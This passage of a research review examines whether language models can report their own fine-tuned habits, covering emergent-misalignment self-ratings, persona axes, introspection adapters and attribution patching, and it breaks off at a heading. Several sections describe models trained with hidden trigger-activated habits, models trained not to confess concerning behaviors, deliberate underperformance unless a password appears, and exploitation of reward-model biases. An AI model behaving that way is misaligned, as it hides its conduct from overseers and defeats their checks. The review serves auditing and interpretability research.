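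In another test, the models had to pick out their own answer from a pair in which one answer was harmful and the other harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. Weckauff and colleagues call this output recognition, but a model that preferred harmless text would produce the insecure-code model's results without recognizing its own answers. The test may therefore be another measure of which character the model identifies with.

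The team also found, in a preliminary analysis of activations, that the direction that predicted harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the direction that predicted self-assessment within every model. For both behavior and self-assessment, classifiers trained on one model worked well on the others. If this holds up, misaligned models share a representation of harmful behavior and a separate representation of self-described misalignment, but whether the two change together depends on the training data.

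We would expect a shared self-assessment direction if all domains used one reporting pathway, but also if the direction only represented the content of the answer "I am misaligned", however the model arrived at it. The low similarity between the behavior and self-assessment directions may partly reflect the different tasks from which the activations came, as Li and colleagues' similarities depended on format. Steering along the behavior direction and checking whether the self-ratings change would be more informative than measuring similarity.

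### General axes of personality

The shared component may be broader than harmfulness. *The Assistant Axis* studies the main ways a model's character can vary in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean across roles and computed the principal components. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like the model's usual Assistant persona. It was very similar in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 between models.

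They repeated this with 240 traits. The main axis had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. "Impulsive" was among the traits least like the usual Assistant in Qwen, but it wasn't in the shortlists for the other two models. Both gambling and careless programming could plausibly move a model toward the flippant end. A model that moved that way might describe itself as less careful in several domains, which would look like a general link between behavior and self-report.

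This axis could be a kind of self-model, since one end is the character the model normally presents as itself. Steering away from that end also made the models more willing to claim other identities. However, similar dimensions organize impressions of other people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen 2.5-7B. They compared the similarities between these directions with how the same traits go together in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The two patterns correlated at 0.77. When the team left character names out of the prompts used to extract the directions, the correlation was still 0.64 on a smaller set of traits.

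The model's two main axes corresponded to warmth and competence, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another. The directions also produced personality profiles that agreed with human ratings for 256 characters whose dialogue the team had not used to extract them. So the model can use one set of trait directions for any character, including the Assistant. This fits the Alice result and doesn't require a representation reserved for the model itself.

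Warmth and competence might also help explain the mixed results for insecure code. A programmer who leaves security holes could be malicious or merely incompetent. Questions about good and evil mostly concern malice, so a model whose training had lowered its apparent competence might describe itself as careless but not evil. The studies of emergent misalignment don't separate these explanations.

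### What a large shared component can mean

The largest figure for a shared component comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that they loved a certain animal or felt a certain emotion, then asked them to continue sequences such as lists of numbers. In these prompted models, 77% to 95% of the reproducible shift caused by a trait was common to all the traits.

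The common part had little to do with personality. Loving something, hating it and thinking about it changed the model's internal state in similar ways, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.89. Kim and Choi describe the common part as a generic effect of attending to a target, which also makes the model follow the pattern in the prompt less closely. In models fine-tuned to have a favorite animal, the shared shift was in the same direction as in control models trained on the same sentence templates with random animals, so the format alone caused it. Kim and Choi did not test self-report.

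A generic component can easily produce high cosine similarities. Suppose each trait vector is g + sᵢ, where g is common to all traits and sᵢ is specific to one. If the specific parts have equal length and are perpendicular to g and to one another, any two trait vectors have a cosine similarity of

|g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

where |s| is the length of each specific part. If g makes up 77% of the squared length, the similarity is 0.77, the same as between the medical and financial directions in Olmo. The number alone can't show whether g represents harmfulness, a departure from the usual Assistant or the format of the training data. The removal experiments show that the shared direction affects misalignment, but they need a harmless control to rule out the other explanations.

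Subtracting the average over many traits is a simple way to remove a generic component. Kim and Choi did this, and what remained still identified the right trait. The principal components in *The Assistant Axis* also come from vectors with the average removed, so the main axis can't represent only that some persona is active. It could still represent how far that persona is from the Assistant.

### How insecure code can look both isolated and connected

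Whether two domains seem linked can depend on the question asked. Suppose a hypothetical model has an activation with three entries, which represent security holes in code, errors in medical advice, and general harmfulness. Training on insecure code adds the vector c = (3, 0, 1) to the activation, and training on bad medical advice adds m = (0, 3, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 1 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

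If the model's report about code security depends on the first entry, adding m leaves it unchanged, and insecure code looks isolated. If its report about harmfulness depends on the third entry, c and m both raise it by 1, and the domains look connected. Removing c's direction from m gives

m − 0.1c = (−0.3, 3, 0.9)

so the vector keeps 90% of its effect on the harmfulness report. A researcher who looked only at the cosine similarity and this removal test would conclude that the two vectors have almost nothing in common, even though they change the harmfulness report in exactly the same way. Setting the third entry of the activation to zero would eliminate both changes while leaving the report about code security alone.

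The actual experiments cover different parts of this question. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered with risk vectors, they asked the model about its code but not about its general character. Vaugrante and colleagues asked trivia and code models about their general character, but did not ask the trivia models about code. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave itself low ratings, which shows that training on code can affect a model's reports about both its code and its general character. This result does not show whether training in another domain would affect the report about code.

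Researchers could fill this gap by training one copy of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice, then asking both about their code, their medical advice and their harmfulness in general. If harmfulness is the shared trait, both copies should describe themselves as more harmful, but only the first should describe its code as insecure.

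## One adapter that makes models report many different behaviors

If all kinds of behavior share one reporting pathway, training models to describe some of their habits should also help them describe others. The strongest evidence for this comes from introspection adapters, which researchers train on many models with known habits. They then attach an adapter to a new model and ask the model to describe itself. With the adapter, models often report habits the adapter wasn't trained on. But some models never mention their actual habit and confidently describe one they don't have.

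### The first reporting adapters

The method grew out of Diff Interpretation Tuning, where a "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 copies of a model and gave each a favorite topic, such as the NBA. A copy brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one additional adapter across 4,660 of the copies so that each would name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

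In a second experiment, they trained each of 8,860 copies on 100 news stories that expanded on a single headline without including it. They trained a second adapter to make each copy state its headline. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores with each adapter on both kinds of copy.

| Adapter | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
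| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own task and very poorly on the other, and the same was true of Gemma3-4B. The adapters were always asked the question they had been trained on, but another model converted their answers into the right format, so if a news copy had named "boat racing" as its topic, it could have earned some credit for a headline about a boat race.

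Goel and colleagues think their training set was too small and too uniform. All the copies in an experiment had learned the same kind of thing and were asked the same question. An adapter could therefore succeed by learning how fine-tuning encodes a favorite topic, without learning anything that applies to other behaviors.

The team also trained an adapter to make the copies state the secret code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models tried. The copies could still name their topics when the trigger was an unfamiliar kind, such as an invisible character. Wang and colleagues' risk models likewise followed their trigger but could not report it. Both results suggest that models can describe a habit much more easily than what triggers it.

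### How introspection adapters learn

Shenoy and colleagues used larger models, an extra training stage and 682 training models in eight categories. Some models had an odd habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others showed a habit only after a trigger, or only rarely. Some followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The rest played harmful roles, played harmless roles, had harmful habits hidden among harmless ones, or answered certain questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password.

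Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the small adapter that gives model i its habit, and A the introspection adapter. For most categories, the training had four steps:

1. The team told M to behave in a certain way, kept the responses that showed the habit, and trained Δᵢ on them without the instruction.
2. They wrote first-person descriptions of the habit, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", as answers to questions about the model.
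3. They attached A to these models in turn and adjusted only A, to make the descriptions as probable as possible.
4. They attached A to models left out of step 3, collected their reports, and had another model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained A to prefer reports with a score of at least 7 over reports that scored at least 2 points lower.

Step 3 minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

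where x is a question, y is the correct description, and E is the average over models and questions. Because A is the same for every model, it can't store a separate answer for each. When two models receive the same question, A can reduce the loss on both only by making the report depend on what Δᵢ does to the model.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to discourage reports of habits the model doesn't have. This step improved accuracy both on the training categories and on outside models.

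One weakness is that some questions reveal part of the answer. The team varied the questions by category, so some ask which harmful tendency is most characteristic of the model, and others describe a task and ask what rule the model uses for it. An adapter could use these questions to narrow down the answer without any information from Δᵢ.

### What more varied training added

To measure the effect of variety, the team trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories of behavior, then tested the adapters on models with new behaviors from the training categories. The share of correct reports rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven.

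They also used AuditBench, an outside benchmark of 56 models with 14 concerning habits among them, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Its designers had trained the models not to confess. On this benchmark, the share of correct reports rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then leveled off.

The rise to 64.4% may overstate how well reporting transfers between categories. If the test always covered all seven categories equally, an adapter trained on more categories was also tested on fewer new ones. For example, an adapter that scored 64.4% on its own category and 13.2% on each of the other six would average 20.5%. Qwen3 models without an adapter scored below 10% in a similar test, so the transfer to a new category could be small.

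AuditBench is therefore the better test of generality, and 10% is low. But larger models did better. On new habits from familiar categories, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. With an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models gave at least one correct report. Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important difference between their work and Goel and colleagues' work. The number of training models mattered less, since using 40% of them was enough to match the AuditBench result from using them all.

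The team also tested a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The tested model had 52 known habits. Over 100 questions, it reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, even though the adapter's training had taught each model to report only one. But it never reported that the habits were aimed at getting high scores. A follow-up, *WaXup* (2026), adds merged models with two behaviors each to the training data.

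### How much a single vector can do

The full adapter for Qwen3-14B had rank 16 and acted on every layer. Shenoy and colleagues also trained much smaller versions. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A single vector, added at layer 20, made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as without an adapter.

The vector result is the best evidence for a general pathway in the original model. The vector is the same for every model and every question, so it can't contain a rule that links one model to tidal pools and another to fire safety. If two models with the same added vector give different but correct reports, the difference must come from the models themselves. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapters bring out a latent ability instead of teaching a new one.

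The rate may still have been low after the increase. If it was below 10% without an adapter, as in the comparison of model sizes, the vector raised it to less than 24%. Chat models often answer questions about themselves with generic claims about being helpful. Some of the increase could come from the vector making them more likely to report odd behavior of any kind, which would produce more correct reports but also more false ones.

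Scoring each report against other models' habits too would show how many matches are due to chance. This matters because the grading was lenient. For example, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that gives very long answers.

The team also examined Qwen3-14B's activations with the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into token scores as if they came from the last layer. They used a version of the model that had learned to add a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When it answered a question about itself without an adapter, words related to these labels were prominent in some layers but faded before the last ones. With a rank-1 adapter, the words stayed prominent through the last layer and appeared in the model's self-report.

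This is a single example, and prominent words about safety gear don't show that the model represented the habit as a fact about itself. But the example fits the shared-concept explanation of the risk results if the adapter helps the strengthened concept influence the model's answer.

### Confident reports of the wrong habit

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the general adapter on seven Qwen3-14B models, each with a different hidden habit. They asked each model 100 questions about itself and sampled five answers per question. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right habit.

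| Hidden habit | Share of questions with a hit |
|---|---|
| Inserting French phrases into English answers | 1.00 |
| Formatting answers as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| Giving dangerous advice, after training on poisoned fish recipes | 0.37 |
| Bringing up German nationalism, after training on former German place names | 0.33 |
| Giving false answers, after training on wrong trivia | 0.08 |
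| Phrasing answers as requests for cooperation | Near 0 |
| Switching entirely to French | 0.00 |

Differences in subject don't explain these results. Inserting French phrases and switching to French are very similar habits, yet one scored perfectly and the other scored zero. For the two models at the bottom of the table, at least 99% of answers described a distinctive habit the model didn't have.

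The adapter may have scored perfectly on two habits because it was trained on them. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the data split from the released training code and found both habits in the training portion, but they could not confirm that the released adapter used this split. If it did, the adapter's highest score on a habit it was not trained on was only 0.37.

The results also depended on how a model had acquired its habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the habit of inserting French phrases again, this time with a rank-64 adapter on 31 of the 40 layers. The general adapter's score fell from 1.00 to 0.10, and it stayed low when they included the missing layers. Their own method scored between 0.61 and 0.81 on the different versions, so information about the habit was still present. The general adapter seems to respond both to the habit and to how fine-tuning writes it into the weights.

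### An adapter aligned to each model's own direction

An alternative is to train a separate reporting adapter for each model. This requires the data used to fine-tune that model, but no examples of correct reports.

They first estimate a direction for the behavior. At each of eight layers, they record the model's activation at the last token before its answer, for up to 500 fine-tuning prompts and the same number of ordinary prompts. They then average the activations for each set of prompts and subtract one average from the other to get a direction vₗ for each layer l.

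They then train the adapter on 37 questions, each with the start of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". These texts never mention the habit. The loss has three parts:

L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the model responding to the question. L_A moves the activation hₗ toward the behavior direction:

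L_A = average over layers of max(0, η − cos(hₗ, vₗ))

With η = 0.2, a cosine similarity of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and the penalty disappears once the similarity reaches 0.2.

L_S has the same form but uses a direction that separates describing a habit from performing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński derived this direction from 168 pairs of responses. In some pairs, one response mentions a foreign language in English and the other is written in that language. Without this term, the model might start speaking French instead of reporting that it does. The weights are λ_A = 1 and λ_S = 10.

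To find out which parts mattered, the two researchers removed them one at a time for the model that switches to French. They also replaced the behavior direction with a random one by multiplying vₗ at every layer by the same random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

| Version of the loss | Questions with a correct report in English | Answers in French, out of 500 |
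|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 53% | 7 |
| Without L_A | 16% | 1 |
| Without L_CE | 0% | 498 |
| Without L_S | 19% | 0 |
| Rotated behavior direction | 0% | 0 |

The control shows that the direction has to represent the behavior, and that pushing activations consistently in some direction isn't enough. However, it tested only one rotation and one habit. A more demanding control would use the real direction from another model. If the French model described itself as giving dangerous advice after alignment with the direction from the poisoned recipes, its report would follow the added content regardless of its actual habit.

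The separate adapters had an average hit rate of 0.66 across the seven habits and a control model with no hidden habit, compared with 0.39 for the general adapter. They scored above 0.10 on every model, although the general adapter did better on German nationalism. In 29% of all answers, the model claimed a habit it didn't have, down from 59%. These figures use the best checkpoint for each model, which probably overstates how well the method works. The French model scored 89% in the main evaluation but only 53% in the repeat run shown in the table.

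The reports did more than summarize the fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate adapter for each of five stages of the French model's fine-tuning. At stages when the model rarely followed its trigger, at most 8% of questions produced a hit, compared with more than half once it followed the trigger fairly reliably. The trivia model often described a general tendency to say untrue things, though human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the automatic judge had classified as general.

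Steering the French model with the behavior direction alone worked poorly. At the best setting, the model gave a correct report in English on only 8% of questions, partly because strong steering made it speak French. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' risk vector was enough on its own to change self-report.

### A general pathway or a list of likely habits

The task-specific method trains a new adapter for each model, so its success doesn't prove that all the models used one pathway. But every Qwen3-14B model had the same questions, loss and direction separating describing from performing, and only the models and their behavior directions differed. This is consistent with a general pathway that lets models describe many traits, as long as the trait is active when the model answers. If so, the general adapter might fail on a model because the adapter doesn't activate the right trait.

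Another explanation is that the general adapter has learned a list of likely habits and makes models report one of them. Shenoy and colleagues found that models without any of the training habits tend to report them anyway, especially the original model. Adding the harmless roles to the training categories also lowered the average rate of correct reports on the AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it made harmful habits seem less likely.

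A test on two models that deliberately underperform supports both explanations. With the adapter, the models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't do this. But they mostly described the form used in the adapter's training, such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The adapter seems to have picked up real information about the models, but the details mostly came from its training.

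A report can combine the two sources in the way that Bayes' rule combines evidence with prior expectations:

P(habit | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | habit) × P(habit)

Suppose a model has an unfamiliar habit, but an adapter's training makes a password habit nine times as likely before the model's activations are considered. If the activations favor the unfamiliar habit by a factor of 5, the password habit still leads by 9 to 5, and the model gives a false report. If they favor it by a factor of 20, the report is correct. An adapter like this would work well for familiar habits and strongly represented new ones, but would produce confident errors for weakly represented new ones.

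This combined explanation fits the evidence best. A list alone can't explain why one vector, identical for all models, helps different models give different correct reports. It also has trouble with another of Shenoy and colleagues' results. When they included yes-or-no questions in the training, models were over 90% accurate about whether they had a particular habit. (If most of the correct answers were "no", this would be less impressive.)

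The adapters can also make a model report a habit it had before the adapter was trained. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues used an AuditBench model as the original model, so its habit was present throughout the adapter's training, but they never trained the adapter to report it. They tested two habits this way. The models reported them in 8% and 10% of answers with the adapter and never without it. When the habits were added after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%.

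It's still unclear whether the adapters use the same pathway as models that report their risk-seeking or insecure code without an adapter. Researchers could test this by removing the direction of Shenoy and colleagues' single vector from those models' activations and checking whether reports of both behaviors disappear while the behaviors continue.

### What injected concepts suggest about shared machinery

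Experiments on injected concepts show in more detail how a mechanism can report many different things. Lederman and Mahowald found that a model can often detect that someone has added a concept vector to its activations without being able to name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this in Gemma3-27B using transcoders, which split the computation in an MLP block into many features.

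Some features, called gates, make the model more likely to answer "No" when asked whether there is an injected thought. Different concepts activate different features in earlier layers, and these features suppress a common set of gates. Resetting the gates to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model was made to assume there was an injected thought, the same change reduced its ability to name the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So the gates mainly control whether the model reports anything, and what it reports depends largely on other mechanisms.

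The team also trained a single vector to improve these reports. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive in its reports. Shenoy and colleagues' vector might similarly make models more likely to report whatever habit is already active.

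The signal can also be present when the answer doesn't show it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found traces of injections in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that the final layers suppressed. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Bozoukov and colleagues used the same model to compare risk and insecure code, so a low self-report score in their comparison doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the relevant information.

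Researchers disagree about where the shared mechanism is. In the Gemma study, MLP blocks mattered most and no single attention head was critical. But *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found small groups of attention heads that affect whether a model reports an injection and which of ten positions it names. Both results could be right because the tasks differ, but that would mean even two kinds of report about injections rely on partly different components.

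Training can produce a shared detector that is much less general than it first appears. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors for different concepts turned toward one common direction as they passed through the layers, and their average cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 to 0.75.

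However, detection depended on how the researchers constructed the vectors. It remained high for methods whose vectors resembled those used in training, but fell to 1–9% for three methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the training vectors. The general introspection adapter had a similar weakness when the same French habit came from a different fine-tuning setup. In both cases, training covered many contents but few methods of putting them into the model, and reporting generalized much better to new contents than to new methods.

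## When decisions and self-reports use the same weights

Another way to study the link is to compare the weights a model uses to make a decision with those it uses to describe how it decides. If both tasks depend on the same weights, a change in the behavior should also change the self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, made this comparison in models that had learned the tastes of fictitious characters. The two tasks shared more weights in models that reported these tastes accurately.

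### Random preferences for fictitious characters

The experiment builds on Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom shops for one kind of thing. Macbeth always chooses between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differ on the same five attributes every time, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. For each attribute, the team drew a random preference between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher value of

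U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Here pᵢ is the preference for an attribute, and xᵢ is the option's position on that attribute's range, from 0 to 1. Suppose a character has a preference of 100 for room size and −40 for distance from the city center, and doesn't care about anything else. A hotel with positions of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 50 − 8 = 42, and one with positions of 0.6 and 0.9 scores 60 − 36 = 24. The character chooses the first hotel, although its rooms are smaller.

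The team gave the models 50 choices per character but never the preferences behind them. To measure what the models had learned, the team collected 50 new choices per character from them and used logistic regression to find the preferences that best predicted those choices. In separate conversations, the team showed the model two options and asked how heavily it weighted each attribute, without letting it state a choice, so it couldn't infer its preferences from its own decisions.

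Because the preferences are random, the models can't guess them from common sense. Common sense suggests that people like high ceilings, for example, but the Macbeth described here is just as likely to dislike them. The table shows the correlations for both models.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences and intended preferences | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the fine-tuned model's preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
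| Fine-tuned model's reports and its own preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in research on self-report. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they note that it does not establish the mechanism. Fine-tuning could have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves without monitoring how it makes any particular decision.

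### How far training in self-report carried

The last row of the table comes from a second round of fine-tuning. The models had already learned to choose for all 100 characters. In the second round, the team trained them on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. Because this training never included correct reports for the characters being tested, the improvement must come from something that applies to more than one character.

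The correct answers in this training were the preferences the team had meant to instill, which differed slightly from those the models had learned. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied a similar mismatch by training models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behavior better than they matched the training targets, but only if the targets stayed close enough to that behavior. Self-report training may therefore strengthen an existing link, and Shenoy and colleagues interpret their reporting adapters the same way.

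Plunkett and colleagues then tested preferences that fine-tuning had not instilled. They used 100 new characters making new kinds of purchases, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and estimated the models' existing preferences from the choices the models made. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reports and choices from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they cite from similar research on people is about 0.80.

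This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one for random preferences. A model's existing taste in cereal probably reflects common sense, so the model could report it fairly well by describing what most people like. The training might have taught the models to convert such guesses into suitable numbers. A good control would give another model the same training in reporting and test how well its reports predict the first model's choices.

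The training also carried over only to further choices between two products with five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues claim only that it generalizes "to at least some degree", and they did not test whether it improves reports about anything other than this kind of decision.

### Accurate self-reports that appear late

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, so that they could examine the weights. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained rank-8 adapters on every layer, using only choices. They compare three lists of five numbers for each character: the intended preferences p, the preferences p̂ estimated from the model's choices, and the preferences p̃ that it reports. Their two measures are correlations:

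decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

A model that learned the wrong preferences could still have a faithfulness of 1 if it reported them accurately. A model that reported every preference at half its size could also score 1, because correlation ignores scale. The score for a single character is noisy, since the correlation between two unrelated lists of five numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 characters reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05.

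Before fine-tuning, all the models except the smallest scored above chance on faithfulness, probably because they used common sense both to choose and to report. Fine-tuning brought every model's decision performance to about 0.9. But faithfulness fell as the random preferences replaced the sensible ones, and it began to recover only in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The team then tried 15 other training configurations for this model and kept the best one. After 1,000 training steps, its decision performance was 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, still without any self-reports in the training, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. A model can therefore learn a behavior long before it can describe it accurately, and more training on the behavior alone can make its self-reports more faithful.

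This differs from the risk experiments, probably because those models already had a concept of risk that training could strengthen. The model has no existing concept of Macbeth's random taste in condos, so it has to store that taste somewhere, and some locations that work for making choices may not work for self-reports.

The delay may not be typical, because the team chose the configuration partly for its faithfulness after 2,000 steps, and the published curve comes from one training run. They also trained Gemma-4 models in two sizes. In some runs of the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, decision performance reached at least 0.9 and faithfulness at least 0.8, but the two rose together. In the other runs with strong decision performance, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below.

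The early Qwen model could also report more about the preferences than its score suggests. When the team let it reason in writing before answering, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse. The model may have imagined some choices and inferred the preferences from them. If so, the information was available all along, and the model only later became able to report it immediately.

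### Where the model stores the preferences

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from all the layers before or after a cutoff. They varied the cutoff and measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the intended preferences. Performance changed 5 to 6 layers earlier in the late checkpoint, out of 64 layers, so the preferences seem to have shifted toward earlier layers during training. A faithful Gemma-4 adapter also stored its preferences in relatively early layers, even though its training showed no delay.

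The team hypothesizes that the model already has components that can put preferences into words, but that these components can only use information that reaches them in time. A preference stored in a late layer can still affect the choice between A and B, but it arrives too late for these components to report it.

They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose reports about its choices had never become faithful when they trained all 40 layers. They trained only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers and froze the rest. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more faithful reports than training later layers as well, and the resulting models had a decision performance of at least 0.75.

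Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have improved faithfulness by itself. A control experiment therefore froze the first layers instead. Faithfulness was about zero when only the later layers were trained, and negative when the frozen part was small (5 to 15 layers). The location of the trained layers is therefore a better explanation than the number of trained parameters.

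The freezing experiment is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because it changes where the model can learn and measures the effect. Given its result, researchers running steering experiments should not conclude that two domains have separate couplings until they have checked that each vector enters the model early enough to affect reports in its own domain.

### How attribution patching works

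Accurate reports don't prove that reports and choices depend on the same stored preferences. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how fine-tuning might instead write Macbeth's preferences into the model twice, once for making choices and once for reporting them. The reports would be accurate but would bypass the preferences that produce the choices. In that case, the two tasks should rely on different weights.

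Activation patching directly tests which parts of a model matter. Researchers replace one activation with its value from another run and see how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every part. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a faster approximation that uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. This gives estimates for all the parts in a few passes through the model.

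Atkinson and colleagues used the method to compare faithful and unfaithful models:

1. They froze the early and late 32-billion-parameter checkpoints and trained a small rank-2 adapter on top of each. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same choices, with the same starting values.
2. They gradually scaled the small adapter's output from zero to full strength. At seven points along the way, they multiplied each part's contribution by the gradient, then averaged the results. This gives each part a score for how much it moves the model toward its final answer.
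3. They did this for 50 decision prompts and 50 self-report prompts, which gave one long list of scores for each task.
4. They computed the cosine similarity between the two lists.

The scores cover only the token where the model picks A or B for decisions, and only the tokens that determine the reported numbers for self-reports. A shared answer format therefore can't explain a high similarity.

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of (3, 1, 0) for decisions and (2, 0, 1) for reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 6/√50, or about 0.85. If the decision scores are (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity falls to 3/√50, or about 0.42, because decisions now depend mostly on the third part while reports still depend mostly on the first.

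Scaling the adapter gradually matters because a gradient at a single point can be misleading. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed this version of attribution patching to find the relevant parts of a model more reliably. The difference in similarity between faithful and unfaithful models was 0.06 with one step, but between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that basic attribution patching can overlook parts that matter.

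### What the faithful models share between tasks

The average similarity between the decision and self-report scores was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in the 32 unfaithful models paired with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

The team also added up the scores in each layer. In the faithful models, both decisions and reports depended most on weights in layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reports still depended most on layer 38, but decisions depended most on layer 49. This fits the idea that the reporting components stay in the same place, and reports become accurate when the preferences used for choosing are available there.

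The similarity could also be low if the small adapter barely affected the unfaithful models' reports, because its scores would then be mostly noise. The clear peak at layer 38 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Similar scores don't guarantee that the same parts can do both jobs. Hanna and colleagues found that two sets of components can overlap a great deal without reproducing the same behavior. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested the parts directly. The small adapter changes 448 matrices, seven in each of the 64 layers. They ranked these by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that they recovered is

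1 − D(f, fₖ) / D(f, f₀)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, f is the model with the full small adapter, fₖ is the model with k matrices switched on, and f₀ is the model with none switched on. If k matrices reproduce the full model exactly, the share is 1.

The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the unfaithful adapters to recover the same share. So the matrices that mattered for choosing were also much more useful for reporting, and vice versa. This result is better evidence than the similarity scores because it comes from changing the model.

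But even randomly chosen matrices recovered more of the effect in the faithful adapters. Atkinson and colleagues take this as another sign that the tasks share weights, but the faithful adapters' effects could also be easier to reproduce with any small set of matrices. Ranking the matrices on one task and testing them on that same task would help separate these explanations. If the faithful adapters also needed far fewer matrices in that test, the 8- to 12-fold difference would overstate how much more their tasks share weights.

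Shared weights also don't ensure that a report is correct. The Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to reverse their actual preferences. A model that stored a preference once and consistently reported it with the wrong sign could have a high similarity score, because the method measures which weights affect the numbers, not whether the numbers are right. Atkinson and colleagues go further than their experiments justify when they treat high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness.

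### New characters on an old pathway

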